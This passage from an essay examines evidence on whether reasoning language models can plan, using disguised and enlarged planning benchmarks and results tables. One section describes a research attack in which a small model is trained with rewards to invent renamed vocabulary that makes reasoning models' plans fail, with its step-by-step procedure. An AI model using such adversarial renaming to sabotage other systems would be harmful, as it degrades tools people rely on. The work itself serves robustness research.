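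However, the claim that reasoning models can't guarantee correctness is nearly worthless as evidence about whether they plan, because people don't offer guarantees either. In the group's own tests, Valmeekam and colleagues found that some people failed to produce a valid Blocksworld plan, and an early version of the study gives a preliminary human score of 70% for finding the shortest one. Nobody concluded that the people who failed were unable to plan, let alone that those who succeeded had only retrieved an answer. When mistakes would be serious, as in surgery or aviation, people add checklists and second opinions, which is roughly what LLM-Modulo does for a model.

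No test score can refute the objection that these models don't guarantee correct answers. The objection is therefore a poor replacement for the claim about disguised problems, which o1's results refuted.

Soundness is also easy to add whenever critics can measure its absence, because scoring a model's plans requires a verifier. Anyone who has a verifier can discard the plans it rejects, which leaves a sound system with the same score. Corrêa and colleagues, who checked every plan with a validator, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 competition-style problems, against 234 for the best classical planner. If the model had output only the validated plans, it would have matched the planner's soundness and still solved more problems. The planner's further advantage, completeness, did not help it with the 126 problems it failed to solve within its limits.

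By the standard set out earlier, the soundness objection makes no new prediction. Raising it doesn't in itself retract an earlier claim either, since the group held the same view before o1. The objection gives organisations a good reason to be cautious about letting a model act on its plans unchecked, and better models weaken that reason only gradually. But a critic who answers the question of whether a model can plan by saying that it offers no guarantee is making a concession. The original argument was that language models fail because they don't plan, and a critic who still believed that of reasoning models would point to their failures.

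## Disguised and enlarged problems as tests of the new claims

Renaming and enlarging problems are especially useful ways to test whether a model plans or recalls. Renaming removes the familiar words that could help the model recall a solution, but leaves everything a planner uses. Enlarging keeps the familiar words and rules but makes the problem much larger than any example the model is likely to have seen, because few worked solutions are published for, say, Blocksworld problems with 300 blocks.

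Success on these tests is stronger evidence than failure, because both tests also make problems harder in ways unrelated to memory. Renaming makes a problem harder to read as well as harder to remember. Enlarging a problem makes the answer longer, so a system that makes occasional slips has more chances to make one. It also makes the problem harder for classical planners. LAMA, which does not work from memory, failed on 17 of 45 large Blocksworld problems.

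The critics' claims make different predictions about the two tests, and some make none.

| Claim | Disguised problems | Larger problems |
|---|---|---|
| Language models retrieve approximately (the original claim) | Scores near zero | A steep fall beyond the sizes of familiar examples |
| Reasoning models are a separate class | Reasoning models lose much less than vanilla ones | None |
| Training compiles reasoning into retrieval | A small loss if the model has compiled rules, a large one if it has compiled habits tied to particular words | Reliable answers up to a horizon, which more training moves outward |
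| Intermediate tokens need not mean anything | None | None |
| Reasoning models offer no guarantee | At least some failures | At least some failures |

### New problems in eight competition domains

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp ran both tests at once. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, 360 in all, using the competition's range of sizes. PlanBench's standard Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks, whereas theirs have between 5 and 477. Their problems in Miconic, an elevator domain, have up to 470 passengers.

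Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per problem and no tools. VAL checked the plan. For the disguised version, the researchers replaced every action, predicate and object name with a random string. They compared the models with LAMA and with two winners of the 2023 competition. DecStar had won the track for finding plans quickly, and Scorpion Maidu had won the track in which any valid plan counts but shorter ones score better.

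| System | Plain problems solved | Disguised problems solved | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −5.7% |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −12.9% |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −25.9% |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −11.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 | −40.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
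| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and the planner Scorpion Maidu are roughly level. Gemini's lead on the plain problems depends on Childsnack, a domain about making sandwiches for children with allergies, where it solved 44 problems and the planner solved 23. Without that domain, the planner would lead by 211 to 201. The planner was well ahead in Rovers (31 to 16), which involves coordinating vehicles on another planet. Chance also affects the scores, because each model had only one attempt. In Transport, a delivery domain, Gemini solved four more problems when the names were disguised as random strings than when they were left intact, and there is no obvious reason why the disguise would help.

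The drop from disguising the names is more informative than the ranking. R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved almost the same number of plain problems (157 and 161), but R1 solved only 93 of the disguised ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 142. A model's dependence on familiar words is therefore partly separate from its planning ability, as o1-mini's results had already suggested. GPT-4.1, the strongest vanilla model in the comparison, solved 20 plain problems and none of the disguised ones. The critics' original finding still describes vanilla models, though GPT-4.1's score on the plain problems was already too low for a large drop.

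According to Corrêa and colleagues, the models do best where the same pattern of actions repeats. In Spanner, a worker can solve the problem by picking up every spanner on the way to a gate and using them to tighten the nuts there. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 Spanner problems, while the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 30. Sokoban has no comparably simple rule, and there Scorpion Maidu solved 22 problems and Gemini 15. This fits the exception that the critics allowed in 2024 for tasks that only require continuing an obvious pattern. But a model still has to find the pattern, and Gemini solved 44 problems in the disguised version of Spanner, where the preconditions and effects are written in random strings.

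The paper's first version, posted in November 2025, compared R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 with LAMA alone and concluded that language models had narrowed the gap to planners. The 2026 revision added the two Gemini 3 models, the older GPT models and the two competition winners. It reached a stronger conclusion despite a harder comparison, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead would have been 41 problems instead of 11 against LAMA alone.

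Corrêa and colleagues now write that the question of whether language models can plan "is settling", but they acknowledge limits to the result. They accepted any valid plan, and classical planners keep a decisive advantage at finding the shortest one. The planners typically took seconds on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory, whereas R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips.

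### Recognising a domain through the disguise

Replacing every word in a planning problem with random strings may not fully disguise it, because Gemini's intermediate text often still names the original domain. For instance, it recognises Sokoban from a grid on which an agent pushes things. Corrêa and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile (in which robots paint a floor), Sokoban and Transport, and never recognised Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. A model that recognises a domain can draw on what it learned about that domain in training.

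If recognition explained Gemini's success, its score should have stayed about the same in the four domains it recognised and fallen in the other four. The totals by domain are below, with the plain score first and the disguised score second.

| Model | Four domains that Gemini recognised | Four domains that it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 104 → 97 | 141 → 134 |
| GPT-5 | 73 → 43 | 132 → 109 |
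| DeepSeek R1 | 50 → 12 | 107 → 81 |

Gemini's score fell by seven in both groups. It therefore solved 134 disguised problems in domains it gave no sign of recognising, which is hard to explain by memory of those domains.

However, GPT-5 and R1 lost far more in the four domains that Gemini recognised than in the rest. Perhaps models rely heavily on familiar words in these domains, and Gemini avoided the loss by working out which domain it was in. If so, recognition could account for part of Gemini's advantage over GPT-5 in those four, but not for its results in the others.

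The researchers used Gemini's intermediate tokens to infer whether it had recognised a domain, but the Arizona group's maze experiments are a reason not to treat such text as a full record. A model could recognise Spanner without naming it. Testing on an invented domain with no published counterpart would avoid this problem.

Recognising a domain is much less than remembering a plan. Someone who sees that a puzzle is Sokoban knows that pushing a box into a corner is usually a mistake, but still has to solve the puzzle, and these puzzles were new. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch. This strategy is well known, but using it with several hundred blocks still requires the model to keep track of where each one is.

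### Searching for the most damaging names

Random strings are an arbitrary disguise, and other names may do more harm. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model to find them. The procedure resembles the one DeepSeek used for R1, except that the reward goes to names that make another model fail:

1. The attacking model, a version of Llama with three billion parameters, proposes four sets of new names for the actions, facts and objects.
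2. A program inserts each set into a planning problem and changes nothing else.
3. A reasoning model, DeepSeek-V3.2, tries to solve the renamed problem.
4. The attacker earns a reward if the plan fails, plus a small bonus for names far in meaning from the originals, and training makes successful sets of names more likely.

A solver confirmed that every renamed problem used in the tests still had a solution. Obadinma and Zhu then tried the names on four other reasoning models, all released in 2025, using Blocksworld with up to five blocks and two simple grid tasks. In Go To Object, the model must direct an agent to a particular object, and in Unlock, the agent must fetch a key and open a door. The table gives success rates with the original names, random English words, and names from the trained attacker.

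| Model | Blocksworld | Unlock | Go To Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025 version) | 89% → 56% → 33% | 83% → 73% → 14% | 97% → 94% → 29% |
| o4-mini | 92% → 44% → 40% | 93% → 57% → 16% | 100% → 94% → 60% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | 91% → 28% → 22% | 59% → 47% → 26% | 92% → 76% → 70% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93% → 21% → 12% | 83% → 80% → 55% | 98% → 94% → 81% |

According to the paper's summary, the attack can cut performance by over 70%. Relative to the original score, performance fell by at least 70% in five of these twelve cases. On Go To Object, gpt-oss-120b lost only about a sixth of its successes. In Blocksworld, random words accounted for most of the drop in every model's score. The trained attacker's names lowered scores by a further 23 percentage points for R1, but only 4 to 9 for the other three models. The attack was most effective against R1 on the grid tasks, perhaps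 because the attacker had trained against a model from the same company.

These are serious failures on easy problems, and a classical planner would have had none of them. They show that none of the four models treats names as arbitrary labels, but the names may have interfered with reading the problem, planning, or both.

Obadinma and Zhu tested this by asking each model to guess an ordinary name for each strange one, then solve the problem rewritten with its guesses. On Go To Object, o4-mini's success rate rose from 60% to 98%. In Blocksworld, where the models recovered only about half of the meanings, o4-mini rose from 40% to 64% and R1 from 33% to 55%. GPT-4 had failed a similar test in 2023, scoring 10% even with a dictionary of the names in its prompt. The newer models could often work out what the names meant and then plan, but they did worse when they had to do both at once.

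R1's text on one Blocksworld problem shows how this can happen. The attacker had replaced "is on" with "suddenlyfurnacesundermine" and given the blocks similar compound names. R1 wrote that its first action was impossible because a required fact did not hold, and that perhaps it had misunderstood the objects. Then it submitted the plan anyway. R1 had applied the precondition correctly, which a system that only matched familiar text would not be expected to do, but it stopped searching for a better plan. On Go To Object, R1's text contained about 61 phrases such as "wait" or "but" per attempt with the original names, and about 4 when the trained attacker's names worked well. When a verifier reported failures and R1 could try up to three times, it solved 76% of the Blocksworld problems with the attacker's names, compared with 33% without this feedback.

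A worst-case disguise tests reading, planning and persistence together. To separate them, researchers could keep the disguised names and ask whether a single action is allowed in a given state. A model that gets these single steps wrong hasn't understood the description, while one that reliably gets them right but still can't produce a plan has trouble with planning.

Models also need enough tokens to handle unfamiliar names. Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more intermediate tokens on disguised problems, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* reports that success on small Blocksworld problems fell from 67.5% with no predicates renamed to 40.0% with all of them renamed. The researchers capped each answer at 2,048 tokens, so their result may exaggerate how much renaming would hurt a reasoning model with a higher limit.

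Even with the attacker's names, these models scored between 12% and 40% on Blocksworld, above the level of 2024. No vanilla model had reached 5% on the fixed Mystery vocabulary, even though it was not optimised to make models fail. The comparison is rough because the prompts and problems differ. Obadinma and Zhu did not test Gemini 3.1 Pro or any other leading model of 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro's small loss with random strings suggests that it would hold up better, but names chosen to cause failure are a harsher test.

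### Apple's puzzles and the reply

The best-known test using enlarged problems is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), which compared reasoning models with standard versions from the same developers, such as DeepSeek's R1 and V3, on four puzzles. The researchers made each puzzle harder by adding disks, checkers, blocks or people waiting to cross a river. On small puzzles, the standard models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On the largest, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. The paper concludes that reasoning models fail at larger sizes than standard models do, but eventually meet the same fundamental limitations.

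The Tower of Hanoi shows why a collapse in accuracy is hard to interpret. A player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length. Suppose a model gets 99% of moves right at every puzzle size, and one wrong move ruins the answer. It would solve 53% of puzzles with six disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and about 0.003% with ten. A graph of its accuracy would seem to show a sudden collapse, even though the model works the same way at every size.

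*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose acknowledgments credit the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, objected that the test confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. It argued that some puzzles needed answers longer than the models could output, and that others had no solution. Both objections have some merit. If each move takes about ten tokens, solving the Tower of Hanoi with 13 disks requires about 82,000 tokens, more than many models could write in 2025. The river-crossing puzzle is impossible with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, so a model that declines to solve it is right.

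But these objections cover only some of the failures. At the same ten tokens per move, a ten-disk answer needs about 10,000 tokens, so length alone can't explain a failure there. The impossible river crossings don't affect the scores for disks or blocks. The reply is right that the results don't establish a fundamental limit on reasoning, but it doesn't show that the models of 2025 could have solved the larger puzzles if allowed longer answers.

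Later models wrote much longer correct answers. Corrêa and colleagues found several valid plans of more than 200 steps, including a 1,729-step plan by GPT-5 in the Miconic elevator domain. That is longer than the shortest solution to a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, which has 1,023 moves. A longer plan isn't necessarily harder to devise, though. An elevator that carries one passenger at a time needs at most four actions for each of them (move, board, move, depart), so a very long plan can consist of one short routine repeated hundreds of times. The model would still need an error rate of about one action in 2,500 to produce a flawless 1,729-step plan even half the time.

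### A proposed limit of 19 to 31 steps

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) propose a specific limit. Their main test is a puzzle in which the model must rearrange up to 16 items by swapping neighbours. They define a puzzle's depth as the smallest number of swaps that solves it, and a model's horizon as the depth at which its accuracy falls to 50%. Across twelve models, the horizon ranged from 19 to 31. It was 22 for GPT-4o, 29 for R1 and 31 for o3-mini.

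According to their model, the risk of error grows with every step because the network's attention to the earlier state becomes more diffuse. With the values they fitted to GPT-4o, the chance of completing *d* steps without a mistake is at most

exp(−0.02*d* − 0.0005*d*²)

This falls to one half at about 22 steps and to about 4 in 100 billion at 200 steps. If similar numbers applied to all language models, a valid 200-step plan would be almost impossible, but the planning results include several.

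The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Guo and colleagues did not test GPT-5 or any Gemini 3 model; their newest model was Claude Opus 4.5. They also ran the reasoning models at medium effort and say that these models' horizons are therefore lower bounds. Their figure marks the depth at which a model fails half the time, whereas the longest valid plans are a model's best results. Still, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of 45 Blocksworld problems from a set that ran up to 477 blocks, so its successes with large problems were not isolated.

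Guo and colleagues go further and suggest that the limit comes from the architecture and that training can't remove it. Their main evidence is that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 worked solutions raised its accuracy on the deeper puzzles by only 0.9 percentage points. This tested one small model and one kind of training, without the reinforcement learning that made R1 different from its base model. Two other results also fit poorly with a fixed architectural limit. The smaller o3-mini had a longer horizon than o3, which the paper attributes to how o3-mini reasons while answering. The measured spread of attention also accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors that the paper's model requires.

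Their practical finding is stronger. On their own, the models solved 17% to 42% of puzzles deeper than 20 swaps. They solved 76% to 94% when they could call a search program, and the remaining failures came from mistakes in passing the problem to the program or copying its answer. This supports the critics' old advice to leave exact search to other software where it exists, whether or not the models' limit is permanent.

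### Models from autumn 2026

Gemini 3.1 Pro is no longer Google's newest model, and results on disguised or very large PDDL problems are hard to find for its successors and their rivals. Planning research often lags behind model releases. In October 2026, for example, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues reported that their best system solved 78% of solvable tasks when it wrote the whole plan in advance and at most 40% when it acted step by step, but they used older models without reasoning training.

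Robotics offers more recent evidence, though of a different kind. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on twelve sets of simulated robot-control tasks. The model first studied demonstrations where these were available, and in most tests it could take up to ten times the usual number of steps. It reached 81.9% on one demanding set of tasks for robot arms and 87.3% on another for robotic hands. It did worst on long household chores and navigation routes, where it struggled to keep track of what it had finished. In one prototype test, it focused on the current step and left a refrigerator open.

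This resembles the trouble with long plans, but a robot can also fail because it misjudges a distance or drops something, and familiar household words help it a lot. GPT-6.1 Sol's high scores on everyday planning problems in Bangla have the same limitation, because those problems are short and use ordinary vocabulary. Running a 2026 model on the 360 disguised problems would be a much more direct test, and VAL could check the answers automatically.

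### Results against predictions

The original prediction that language models in general would fail on disguised problems has proved wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 of 360, most of them far larger than the problems on which GPT-4 had scored close to zero. After o1 appeared, the critics narrowed the prediction to vanilla models, and in 2025 it still held for at least one of them, GPT-4.1, which solved none of the disguised problems.

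Treating reasoning models as a separate class led to a correct prediction, since every reasoning model in the comparison lost less performance than GPT-4.1 when problems were disguised. But their losses range from 6% to 41%, and a single boundary between retrievers and reasoners does not account for that spread. A scale of how much each model depends on familiar words describes it better.

The compilation account also fits the results on larger problems. In September 2024 o1-preview failed on most Blocksworld problems that needed 28 steps or more, and by 2026 models were writing valid plans of several hundred steps. This is consistent with an inference horizon that moves outward with training, but also with almost any view on which the models would improve, because the critics never said how far or how fast the horizon would move. The account's prediction about renamed problems was less definite.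 Gemini did only slightly worse on them, which suggests that whatever training compiled into it works like a rule that applies to meaningless strings nearly as well as to words.

In 2024 the critics also doubted that training on written-out steps would carry over to larger problems. That claim is harder to judge, because Google and OpenAI don't publish their training problems, so outsiders can't tell whether a Blocksworld problem with 300 blocks was larger than any the models were trained on. The maze models, whose training data was public, generalized badly to longer searches. A fair test would be to train an open model only on small planning problems and then give it disguised ones ten times as large.

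These tests cannot check the claims about intermediate tokens and guarantees, so even a score of 360 out of 360 would not refute them.
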